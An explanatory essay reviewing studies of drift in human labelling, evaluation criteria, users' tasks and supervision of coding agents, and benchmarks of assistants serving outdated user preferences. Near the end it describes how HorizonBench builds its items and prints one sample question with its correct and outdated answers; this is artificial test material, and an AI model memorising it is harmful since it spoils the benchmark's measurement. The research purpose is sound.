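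### Concept evolution

People who label examples to train a program to recognise spam or travel pages often change their idea of the category as they work. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) named this concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, and warned that it leads to inconsistent labels, which make the trained program worse.

*Better Machine Learning Through Data*, a keynote talk by Amershi (2016) on this and related work, uses the example of sorting items into "cat" and "not cat". The first few are easy. Then a lion or a poster of a cat appears, and the labeller has to decide whether it counts. Someone who accepts the first lion may decide fifty items later that only pet cats belong. The usual labelling screen has one pile for each answer and no record of the reasons, so the earlier lions stay labelled as cats.

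To find out how common this is, the researchers asked nine machine-learning experts to label the same 200 pages in two sessions, four weeks apart. On average, the experts gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points across experts. For six of the nine, the change was significant on a chi-square test of symmetry.

That test is more informative than the 81.7%. The average expert changed about 37 labels. If the changes were random, roughly as many pages should move into the category as out of it. With two possible labels, a split of 25 to 12 would be significant, but 19 to 18 would not. For most of the experts, then, carelessness alone is an unlikely explanation. But the test can't distinguish a broader idea of the category from a greater willingness to say yes in doubtful cases, which would be a change of standard. It also can't detect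 a change of concept that adds as many pages to the category as it removes.

The researchers' remedy, structured labelling, lets people organise their doubtful cases:

1. The labeller still sorts items into the main categories, but can make groups within each one, such as a group for lions.
2. The labeller writes a short tag on each group as a reminder of what it contains.
3. On changing their mind, the labeller can move a whole group to another category, merge it with a similar group or split it.

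An assisted version also recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items the person has already labelled. The patent *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning* describes how the software can find these matches by comparing the words in each item, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere.

According to Amershi, people using structured labelling revised their labels significantly more often than people using the ordinary screen, yet they labelled more consistently and preferred the structured method. More revision and more consistency go together because a person who decides that lions don't belong in a category can correct all the earlier lion labels at once. The finished labels then reflect one version of the concept instead of several. However, they still record what the labeller thought that day, and structured labelling does not update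 them if the concept changes later.

### How often people disagree with themselves

The experts changed 18% of their labels in four weeks, but people change many labels even when there is no particular reason to think their ideas have changed. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) recruited crowdworkers to label 50 texts for each of four language tasks and to label the same texts again two weeks later. The 16 people who completed all the labeling changed 25.8% of their answers.

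| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Even the most consistent worker repeated only 81.5% of their answers, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%, so the inconsistency did not come from just a few careless ones. A little carelessness is enough to produce such figures. If someone departs from their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 15% of the time, two of their answers to it will differ 25.5% of the time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85).

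One in four is probably too high a baseline for noise in ordinary material, because the researchers deliberately chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about. Some of the changed answers may also reflect real changes of mind. Two earlier studies that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed found that people became less consistent as the interval between judgments grew, one over minutes to days and the other over one week to one month. Opinions may shift gradually, or people may just forget their earlier answers and so stop repeating them.

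Computational linguistics researchers seldom check whether annotators give the same answer when they judge the same item again. A search of more than 80,000 papers in the field found only 56 that reported how often they did. It is even harder to find out why someone answered inconsistently. Abercrombie and colleagues asked two researchers to label each text as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward. The two often disagreed, and the labels they settled on did not predict which texts people would answer inconsistently.

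### Criteria drift

Someone evaluating a language model may not yet know what to look for. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this from a test of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks on a model's answers. A language model proposes criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. The developer then marks a sample of answers good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen generates several candidate checks, some in code and some as instructions to another language model, and keeps the one that best matches the developer's marks.

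In the study, nine people who had built products with language models each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The answers came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was instructed to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence and not extract hashtags.

Participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they found out what their criteria were by grading. Shankar and colleagues called the resulting changes in criteria "criteria drift". One participant who had started by grading found rules that were not in the instructions to the model. Another, who had started with the criteria, said the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples first.

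Five of the nine participants added a criterion when they came across a new kind of bad answer, and five reinterpreted a criterion they already had. For example, two participants began by rejecting any answer in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes turned the hashtag #Nike into the entity "Nike", and wondered whether the rule against hashtags prohibited the company's name or only the # symbol.

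In the formula for S, adding a criterion raises its weight in w(u) from zero. The hashtag case is closer to reconceptualisation, since the participant was reconsidering what the criterion meant. The proper-noun case looks more like a lower standard for one quality, because the participants still wanted proper nouns but had come to accept exceptions. To correct for criteria drift, an evaluator would need to know which of these changes had happened. The evaluator can keep old grades if the only change is a new criterion that those answers happen to meet, but if the meaning of an old criterion has changed, someone has to grade the affected answers again.

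Random inconsistency is a less likely explanation because participants, thinking aloud, could state the new rule and give a reason for it. Their comments also showed, as grades alone would not have, that one participant twice marked an answer as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. High agreement with one's own past verdicts can therefore hide a change of criteria, and a company that pays raters for consistency would encourage them to grade this way.

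Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria settle after an hour or two of grading, because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour, and a new model would behave differently. If they are right, each major update to a learning system could change its users' criteria again. But the sessions were too short to test this, and nobody came back to grade the same answers a month later. The nine participants were also all experienced developers who were asked to write down criteria, which most users never do.

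### Are the new criteria only fitted to the answers people saw?

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria that people wrote before and after seeing a model's answers. It cautioned that seeing more answers may not improve the criteria, because the new ones may suit only those answers, much as a machine-learning model can overfit by learning accidental features of its training examples.

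Their participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had received nutritional advice or tutoring. Each read three requests from the relevant field, such as a request for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers to each request, each from a different language model, and revised or added to their criteria. Five language models did the same exercise.

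People wrote roughly as many criteria after seeing the answers as before, but their attention shifted to what was on the screen. The dietitians wrote no criteria about understandable wording beforehand and an average of 4.2 afterwards. Criteria about visual formatting rose from none to 1.4 among the dietitians and 1.8 among the teachers. The dietitians' criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. These figures count what people wrote or revised at each stage, so the dietitians had not necessarily abandoned their earlier criteria.

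Some of the new criteria only described what an answer already did. When one answer began by saying that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian added that answers should say right away whether a product is ideal. The criteria of experts, lay people and language models also became more alike at this stage, often because they described the same visible features. The language models' results support the objection, because they rarely added criteria about errors or omissions. Criteria can evidently change in response to a set of answers even when nobody has learned more about what the user needs.

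The experts also drew on their professional knowledge. After an answer recommended paleo diets and carb cycling, for example, a dietitian added a rule against both. The rule was therefore not mere overfitting, but it is still tied to the answer that prompted it, so a model that recommended some other unsuitable diet would pass.

Szymanski and colleagues did not include a group that reconsidered its criteria without seeing any answers, so some of the change may have come from another 15 minutes of thought. To test for overfitting, researchers could give people fresh answers from a different model, ask for an overall verdict on each, and check whether the new criteria predict those verdicts better than the old ones. If they don't, a developer who rewrites the criteria after every batch is only fitting them to the latest outputs.

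### Two rounds of ratings by scientists

Researchers can measure change over a longer period by having people judge the same item again. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, a November 2025 study from Duke University, did this with 63 researchers from six departments (21 faculty and 42 postdoctoral fellows, graduate students or research staff). Each person rated seven research ideas in their own field and then, typically about three weeks later, another seven. In each round, six ideas came from an AI system and one, the control, came from a published paper by someone else. The control idea was the same in both rounds. All the ideas had the same format, and participants did not know that one would be repeated.

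In each of two rounds, participants gave seven ideas an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated them on eight narrower dimensions, including originality, clarity and how easily someone could implement them. This produced 7,938 ratings.

The researchers measured consistency with an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences rather than changes between rounds. It would be 1 if everyone repeated their score exactly. For the control idea's overall score, it was 0.586 (95% interval 0.348 to 0.759). One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the researchers could be confident that the change wasn't noise. Consistency on the separate dimensions was also moderate at best, and was lowest for clarity.

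On average, the control idea scored 0.44 points higher in the second round. If the scientists' standards did shift, they became more lenient, whereas those of Chatbot Arena voters became stricter.

To look for a change in criteria, the researchers estimated how strongly each dimension predicted the overall score and whether this differed between rounds. They inferred these weights, w(u), from the ratings, so the method does not depend on people knowing what influences their judgments. Applicability, clarity and a clear link between action and outcome had the largest weights. None of the eight weights changed significantly between rounds.

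Between the rounds, the researchers also tuned the AI system's evaluator, a language model that chose ideas for participants to rate, to match first-round ratings from 41 faculty members. In the first round, it had chosen six of the 100 ideas generated for each participant, using weights the researchers had set by hand. The researchers corrected its score on each dimension to bring it closer to the human scores, then fitted new weights to predict the overall human score. On first-round ideas held back for testing, the tuned evaluator had a prediction error of 1.86, compared with 15.35 for one that weighted all the dimensions equally. It then rescored the same 100 ideas and chose six for the second round, of which the participant had already rated 2.78 on average.

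The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but the control idea rose by more. When the researchers subtracted each participant's change on the control idea from that participant's change on the AI ideas, the average difference was −0.156, with an interval from −0.766 to 0.454. They concluded that tuning the system to one set of ratings had produced only a transient gain.

### How much of this is drift?

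The average rise of 0.44 points is weak evidence that the scientists' standards changed. Its 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, and if standards had stayed the same, chance alone would produce an average shift at least this large about one time in eight. The researchers repeated the analysis under eight rules for excluding extreme cases. The average rose under all eight, by between 0.31 and 0.48 points, but the rise was statistically significant under only one, which removed three people.

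Individual changes were much larger than the average change. The published figures imply that they had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so a shared rise of 0.44 accounts for only about 4% of the average squared change. The other 96% comes from people's scores moving up or down by different amounts. Some people may have changed their minds, but two ratings of one idea are not enough to distinguish them from people whose scores varied by chance. If opinions drifted steadily, the change should also have been greater for people who waited longer between rounds, but the researchers found no significant sign of that.

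The annotators studied by Abercrombie and colleagues offer a rough comparison. Suppose we turned the scientists' scores into "good" and "bad" by splitting them at the middle of the distribution. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of verdicts that reverse is

arccos(ρ) / π

where ρ is the correlation between the two rounds. A correlation of 0.586 gives 30%, and the ends of the interval give 23% and 39%. The annotators reversed about 26% of their answers in two weeks. The tasks are very different and the annotators had unusually difficult texts, so the match should not be taken too literally. Still, the scientists were about as inconsistent as people labelling tweets and sentences, which leaves no obvious excess that needs drift to explain it.

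The study found that the weights stayed stable, but it could have missed changes in the scientists' criteria. The statistical model estimates one set of weights for the whole group, so it would show no change if half the scientists came to care more about originality and the other half less. The smallest adjusted p-value was 0.071, close enough to the usual threshold of 0.05 that a larger study might well find a change in one of the weights. The survey also supplied the same eight dimensions both times, so participants could not add their own criteria, which was one of the two main changes that Shankar and colleagues observed.

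### What subtracting the control idea does

Subtracting the change in the control idea's rating removes any shift in standards that affects the control and AI ideas equally, but it also adds the random error from rating that idea twice. A participant's average for six AI ideas is fairly steady because the errors partly cancel, but the error for a single control idea isn't averaged out in this way.

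The published figures allow an estimate of how much precision was lost by subtracting the change on the control idea. If a participant's change on the control idea was unrelated to their change on the AI ideas, the uncorrected gain of 0.29 would have had an interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.54, and the subtraction made that interval more than twice as wide. If the two changes were related, the uncorrected interval was wider to begin with and the subtraction widened it by less.

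In either case, the corrected interval of −0.766 to 0.454 contains both zero and 0.29, the full original gain, so the result is compatible with the gain having disappeared or having survived in full. With this much noise, a study of 63 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain only if it were about 0.85 points, nearly three times the original.

There are also reasons to think that 0.44 was too much to subtract. The researchers asked a separate group of 24 people to rate the same seven ideas in both rounds, and their scores rose by 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. The researchers took this as evidence that familiarity with the survey does not raise scores, but it is also an estimate of drift, based on seven repeated ideas per person instead of one. Subtracting 0.13 would leave about half of the gain. However, the group was small and included no faculty, and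 the interval includes 0.44.

The AI ideas that appeared in both rounds of the main study provide another check. When the researchers left them out, the uncorrected gain rose from 0.29 to 0.57 points, and the corrected gain was 0.12. Scores for the repeated ideas must therefore have hardly changed, assuming that people who saw more repeats did not differ in how their scores moved. If the scientists had become more lenient in general, those scores should have gone up too.

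Even so, one round of ratings still can't be treated as the truth. With a consistency of 0.586, even an evaluator that predicted each scientist's settled opinion exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.77 (the square root of 0.586) with a single new score. An evaluator that matches the first-round scores more closely than that has partly fit noise, which will be different next time even if nobody's standards or criteria have changed.

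With one repeated idea per person, a study would need about 200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a shared shift of 0.44 points. Repeating several ideas per person would reduce that number. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* also suggests showing people ideas from tuned and untuned evaluators together in the second round. Any change in the raters would then affect both sets, so the researchers could compare them directly without subtracting a control.

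## How the tasks people bring change with experience

A scientist who rates a saved idea twice does the same task both times, but users of a product choose their own tasks. If those tasks change, the success rate can change even if the system and the users' standards and criteria stay the same.

The tasks people bring can change in three ways. A person may redefine a task, typing the same words as before but expecting more. A person may also bring different tasks, for example moving from emails to contracts, which changes m(x | u) in the formula for S. Or existing users may stay the same while new people arrive with different tasks, which changes p(u).

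Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. When a quarter of requests are hard, its overall success rate is

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%.

When half of them are hard, the rate is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%.

The system is as good as before. Even if the developer had raised the two success rates to 92% and 55%, the overall rate would have fallen to 73.5%.

Any of the three changes could produce the fall to 70%, but a breakdown of the results would look different in each case:

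| What happened | Existing users | Newcomers | Requests labelled easy | Requests labelled hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing users brought harder tasks | 70% | none | 90% | 50% |
| Newcomers brought harder tasks | 80% | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| Existing users redefined their tasks | 70% | none | 77% | 50% |

In the middle row, newcomers send as many requests as existing users, and three-quarters of the newcomers' requests are hard. In the bottom row, a third of the requests that an analyst would label easy have become hard, because users now expect more before they consider a task finished.

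An analyst who reweights the new results to the old task mix gets 80% in the top two rows and can see that the system hasn't changed. Reweighting doesn't help in the bottom row, because the labels haven't changed. The system appears there to have got worse at easy tasks, so its developers might spend months looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

### Bing Copilot users in 2024

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) analysed conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot from April to September 2024 to find out whether individual users change or the user population does. They excluded anyone who had used it from January to March that year, so most of the remaining users were probably new.

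The researchers took two samples from these users. The first has about 1,000 conversations from each day, 175,061 in all, and represents the population. The second contains every conversation from 11,905 people. A simple random sample would have contained few heavy users, so they picked about 250 people who had been active on one day, 250 on two days, and so on up to fifty or more. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then sorted the conversations into nine kinds of task.

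In the population, the task mix changed a great deal in six months:

| Kind of task | First ten days | Last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Information lookup (simple factual questions) | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| Information gathering (comparisons, recommendations, research) | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| Text generation | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| Website navigation (typing "gmail" to get to Gmail) | 5.3% | 1.7% |

Conversations and users' sentences also each became about 1.5 times as long. This could be because people started with simple questions and learned to ask for more.

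The individual histories do not support this. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. The complexity of users' sentences, measured by length, rose only 6–10%, and the share of completed tasks rose by 0–2%. They estimate that the matching changes in the population were about three times as large, and the differences between light and heavy users ten times as large. People active on ten days or fewer showed no significant change in the kinds of task they brought. Some changes went the other way. For example, people active on 11 to 25 days sent fewer messages per conversation over time, while the population sent more.

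Heavy users brought different tasks from the start. Programming made up 8.9% of conversations among people active on 26 days or more, compared with 5.1% among people active on ten days or fewer. Travel made up 1.2% of conversations in the first group and 3.2% in the second. If anything, individuals narrowed their use over time, as the number of different kinds of task and subjects they brought fell by roughly 10–30% between the first and last quarters.

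The population changed because later users were different from earlier ones. Hicke and Tomlinson took people who had been active on one to four days and grouped them by when they first appeared. Those who joined later already behaved like the later population in their first few conversations.

The sampling may exaggerate how different the newcomers were. At the beginning of April, everyone in the population sample was new by construction. By September, many conversations came from people who had kept returning, and they had brought more complex tasks all along. The task mix would have shifted somewhat even if each month's newcomers had been alike. Comparing only people with one to four active days mostly avoids this problem but introduces another, because someone who joined in late September and used the chatbot on four days before the data ended counts as a light user even if they later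 used it daily. Neither problem affects the finding that individuals changed little.

That finding is about averages, however, so individual changes in opposite directions would cancel out, as Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge. Their categories are also too broad to detect a redefined task. If a person asked for a birthday message in April and a business plan in September, both requests would count as generating text.

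The results on task completion are the least certain. To check the language model's labels, the two researchers independently judged 300 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats by people who used GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their data, but skipped some that were not in English. They agreed with each other on only 62% of labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The language model agreed with one researcher on 52% of labels and with the other on 39%.

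These conversations were harder to judge than average, because the researchers had sampled equal numbers that the model labelled completed, partly completed and not completed. If the sample were weighted to match the whole collection, agreement with the model would be 72% and 81%. In just over half of the disagreements between the two people, one chose "completed" and the other "not completed". Most of these conversations had no concrete task, as when a user typed "Hi" and the chatbot asked how it could help. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion as a sign of how concrete a task was. A product's completion rate may rise simply because its users bring clearer requests.

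WildChat's users resembled the heaviest Bing Copilot users, and much of the later data came from automated prompts that repeat a template. A benchmark built from WildChat would therefore underrepresent casual users, who make up most of an ordinary chatbot's audience.

New users sometimes bring simpler tasks, not harder ones. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the share of personal conversations on Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, rose from 35% to 42%. In its *Learning curves* report, Anthropic (2026) attributes part of the shift in task mix to a wave of more casual users, and part to students being on holiday. The level of education needed to understand users' prompts fell slightly, from 12.2 to 11.9 years. Claude's early adopters were often programmers, so growth brought simpler requests, whereas Bing Copilot began with people looking up facts.

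An average can also stay flat while the user base changes. In the year of request logs studied in *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), people who joined later tended to send longer inputs than earlier users, yet input length across all requests remained broadly stable.

### How people phrase their requests

Hicke and Tomlinson found habits in the kinds of task people bring, and Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, looked for habits in how people word their requests. They used 139,535 WildChat sessions held between April 2023 and May 2024 by 7,955 users, identified by anonymised network address. An earlier project had split the opening message of each session into the request itself and the wording around it. In "Please write a Python program. The program will be used to…", for example, the request is "write a Python program", and "please" is part of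 the wording around it.

The researchers counted how many different types of request and wording each person had used so far:

1. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The researchers measure the distance between a new text and the types that the person has already used.
3. If the text is close enough to an existing type, it counts as another instance of it. Otherwise it starts a new type.

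Among the 2,032 long-term users, who had at least ten sessions over at least 15 days, the average counts after i sessions closely followed these curves:

types of request ≈ 0.645 · i + 0.898

types of wording ≈ 1.004 · ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

People kept bringing new types of task but worded their requests in much the same way. After five sessions, they had made about four types of request, using about two types of wording. After twenty sessions, they had made about fourteen types of request but used only three or four types of wording. Each person's wording became more uniform, but it differed from other people's as much as before.

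The two studies measured tasks at different levels of detail, which may explain why one found a steady supply of new requests and the other found fixed habits among Bing Copilot users. Zhu and colleagues would probably treat a cover letter and a wedding speech as different types of request, while Hicke and Tomlinson would count both as text generation. A benchmark made of specific prompts could therefore go out of date for a user even if their broad mix of tasks hardly changes.

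People tended to keep using wording from their first five sessions. Those who wrote "please" early on used it in 29% of their later sessions, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues argue that early use shapes later habits. Their statistical model includes a term for each person's general tendency to use a word, but whether someone used the word early is also fixed for each person, so the model can't fully separate the effect of the first sessions from an existing habit, such as being polite.

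Zhu and colleagues conclude that a new model can prompt people to start exploring again. They studied WildChat, which offered only GPT-3.5 at first and added GPT-4 in October 2023. For 246 people who used both models for more than three sessions, they compared the wording of the last few GPT-3.5 sessions with one another, and then with the first few GPT-4 sessions. The wording differed significantly more between the two sets than within the GPT-3.5 sessions, and about as much as among a typical beginner's first attempts.

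The comparison shows that people's wording changed, but they might have switched to one new habit instead of trying several. They also chose when to move to GPT-4 and may have saved particular tasks for it, which could also have changed their wording. The same study found that people phrase different kinds of task differently, with requests for emotional support differing most.

### Autonomy in Claude Code

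Users of coding agents seem to change more than users of chatbots. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands for a programmer. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. This choice affects the task definition, because users who approve everything in advance are asking for a finished result rather than a series of small actions.

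Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced people also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

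Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise Claude. Beginners check each action before Claude takes it, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, a rising interruption rate does not mean users are growing dissatisfied, and a team would be wrong to use it as a measure of failure.

Users sometimes interrupt Claude because they have redefined the task. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, and in 5% the user was changing the requirements partway through. Since users interrupt 9% of turns, this happens in about one turn in 200. That figure probably underestimates how often people change their minds, because many would wait until Claude had finished and then ask for something else.

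Anthropic compared people with different amounts of experience rather than following the same people from their first session to their 750th. The auto-approval rate could therefore rise with experience even if nobody changed. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 newcomers always use full auto-approval and the other 800 never do. If 40% of the first group and 15% of the second reach 750 sessions, 80 people who always use it and 120 who never do will remain. The rate is then 20% among beginners and 40% among veterans, as in Anthropic's data.

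The users with the most sessions were unusual. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before publication, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. They also reached that number late in the period, after Claude Code had improved.

Anthropic mentions other explanations. Some users may have wanted more autonomy from the start but taken a while to change the default setting, which was manual approval. Experienced users may interrupt more because they bring harder tasks. The number of users also doubled between January and mid-February 2026, which Anthropic suggests is one reason the longest turns became somewhat shorter after growing from under 25 minutes to over 45.

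The mix of tasks also changed. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. These figures combine all users, so we can't tell from them whether programmers took on new kinds of work or other people joined.

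Other evidence suggests that stable differences between people could explain part of the curve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that the autonomy they gave their agents varied more between developers than between activities. A single survey can't show whether the trusting developers had always been so, but it does show large differences between developers that could produce a selection effect.

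Individuals also seem to change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) written by coding agents. It split each person's reviews at the midpoint in time and compared the two halves. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. The departure of stricter reviewers can't explain the rise, since both halves came from the same 400 people. Of those people, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change.

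The reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on the agents' code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Meanwhile, approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers became less careful through habit. But the agents received updates during those months, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality. The study shows that people's behaviour toward coding agents changed, but it doesn't establish whether their standards changed.

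There are plausible reasons for people to adapt more to coding agents than to chatbots. A programmer can run the code and see whether trusting the agent was a mistake. A chatbot, as Zhu and colleagues point out, gives a plausible answer to almost any prompt, so users get little indication that another approach would work better. Users can also adjust a coding agent's autonomy through a visible setting, but no comparable setting helps chatbot users ask better questions.

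But Hicke and Tomlinson measured what people asked a chatbot to do, while Anthropic measured how closely people supervised an agent. The same person could keep bringing the same tasks but stop checking each step. The chatbot data also ends in 2024, while the Claude Code data begins in late 2025, when models were far more capable. To find out whether coding agents are different, researchers would have to follow the same people's tasks and supervision in both kinds of product.

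Even the meaning of the auto-approval rate has since changed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, several subscription plans now start in a mode that replaces manual review, so a new user who lets Claude work without asking may not have chosen to.

### Dissatisfied users who leave

If people who dislike a product stop using it, its ratings rise even though it has not improved. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) examined this at Apple using records from a voice assistant.

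The researchers sampled one interaction from each of about 14,000 smartphone users in August 2021 and had human reviewers judge whether the assistant's response was helpful. Among people with similar devices, requests and previous activity, those who had received an unhelpful response were less likely to return soon afterwards. The gap was largest after about 24 hours, at 3.2 percentage points, and was no longer significant after about a week. Since this was not a randomised experiment, the result depends on the records capturing every important difference between the two groups.

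A second sample followed 5,000 users for six months. The researchers scored each request by its perplexity, which is higher for wording that a language model predicts less well. "What is the weather" scored 3.3, and "How many inches of snow are we supposed to get" scored 20.4. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to respond unhelpfully to high-perplexity requests as to low-perplexity ones.

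In their first month, new users' requests had 30% higher perplexity than those of existing users, but the difference gradually disappeared. Some newcomers may have learned to use simpler wording and stick to what the assistant could do. Others gave up, and the requests of newcomers who were active for no more than 30 days had an average perplexity of 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed. Xiu and colleagues consider both explanations plausible but do not estimate how much each contributed.

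The assistant's success rate rises when users replace hard requests with easy ones, and also when users with hard requests leave. A developer who tests a new version on recent requests therefore measures how well it does the tasks people have settled for.

Satisfaction surveys have a similar problem if they reach only current users. Xiu and colleagues give an example in which 60% of users are truly satisfied, and dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return in the next period. It works like this for 1,000 users, if 90% of the satisfied ones return:

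- Of the 600 satisfied users, 540 return.
- Of the 400 dissatisfied users, 60% return, which is 240.
- Another 100 people come back after a break, of whom 60 are satisfied and 40 are not.

A survey of active users now reaches 600 satisfied people out of 880, and reports 68% satisfaction instead of 60%.

The 30-point gap is an assumption. The largest gap the researchers found after a single unhelpful response was 3.2 points, and with that gap the same calculation overstates satisfaction by only 0.8 points. Repeated bad experiences could drive away many more people than one does, but the researchers did not measure how the effect accumulates.

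Departures also make it harder to tell whether people get better at using AI. In the *Learning curves* report, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and 4 points after it also accounted for model, country and type of use. Experience may have made the longer-term users more skilful, or the least successful people who signed up when they did may have quit, which would raise the success rate of those who remained even if nobody had learned anything. Anthropic could not observe the people who quit.

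In Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, while everyone else abandoned 5–7%. A novice here is someone who seemed to know little about the task at hand, even if they had used Claude Code for months. The study did not record whether novices who abandoned a session came back later.

Which users leave may depend on the system. In Apple's data, newcomers with unusual wording were more likely to drop out. In WildChat, people whose wording varied more in their first few sessions stayed longer. These measures differ, since a person can use unusual wording consistently or switch between several common forms. Still, GPT models handle unusual wording much better than a voice assistant could in 2021, so WildChat users who experimented were probably disappointed less often.

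Xiu and colleagues recommend that survey researchers sample from everyone who has used a product, or from the whole population they are studying, instead of from recently active users. For tests built from logs, they suggest sampling separately from new and established users and from common and unusual wording. They also advise developers to keep the exploratory requests people make before they know what the system can do, because those requests are a better guide to what people wanted from it.

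## Assistants that keep serving a preference the user has outgrown

An assistant with memory keeps a record of what a user wants, and that record can go out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who likes to discuss philosophy Socratically, through questions. She then becomes a chief executive and comes to prefer direct frameworks, but never says so. If she later asks the assistant whether being respected matters more than being liked, and it replies with more questions, it is following the preference she stated without working out that her preference has changed.

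In the formula for S, her criteria w(u) have changed, but the assistant still uses the old ones. It would also have answered badly if it had forgotten how she likes to converse, but better storage and search would help with that. They don't help an assistant infer from a promotion that someone has less patience for questions.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models recognise that a user's circumstances have changed but fail to act on it. In one scenario, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The researchers then asked models whether the user still cycles to work, gave them a request that wrongly assumes so (such as for a bike maintenance plan), and gave them an open request for a commuting plan. The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. When the later remark concerned the same fact as the earlier one,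 such as where the user lives, the model recognised the outdated fact 92% of the time if asked directly, but rejected a request's false assumption only 30% of the time. For indirect changes like the broken leg, the figures were 69% and 14%.

### How HorizonBench creates a change

Nobody can look up what a real user wanted on a given day, so Li and colleagues built their benchmark from simulated users. They decided what each user wanted, then had language models write six months of conversation to match. They published the benchmark in April 2026 and revised it in November.

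1. At conversation t, the user has a hidden state u_t = (v_t,1, …, v_t,K), a list of K preferences. Each v is one of several possible values. For example, the preferred structure of a reply might be "storytelling" or "step-by-step plan".
2. The state stays the same until a life event occurs. Each event has a 15% chance of changing between two and five linked preferences, as when a new diet affects someone's choice of restaurants and then their social plans.
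3. A short conversation mentions the event without stating the new preferences. Later conversations follow the new state and may reveal it.
4. At least 30 days after a preference last came up, the user says something to which it is relevant. The model being tested reads the history and picks one of five replies. If the preference has changed, one of the four wrong replies fits its original value.
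5. Five language models try each question without the full history, and the researchers keep it only if all five get it wrong. Of 45,006 candidates, 4,245 survived, and 59% of those involve a changed preference.

One question concerns a simulated restaurant owner in Philadelphia. In September, after a break-up, she tells the assistant that she wants someone to listen rather than lecture, and asks for more stories. By November, after life events that include a fire at the restaurant and a national award, her hidden preference for emotional support has changed from storytelling to a step-by-step plan. In December, on the eve of a radio debate about rezoning her block, she asks for a "confidence jolt", and the model must choose among five replies. The correct one gives her three steps for the debate and an instruction to write three lines on a card. The outdated one is a story about a lone advocate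 walking to City Hall at dawn. The other three offer reflective questions, quick tips and sympathy. All five suit the occasion, so the model has to use the history to choose.

The main measure is the distractor rate, the share of a model's wrong answers that pick the outdated reply. If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, the rate would be 25%. A model with 60 wrong answers would then pick the outdated reply 15 times, so picking it 30 times would suggest that the model was still following the old preference. This assumes that the four wrong replies are otherwise equally likely to be picked. The second measure is the difference in accuracy between changed and unchanged preferences.

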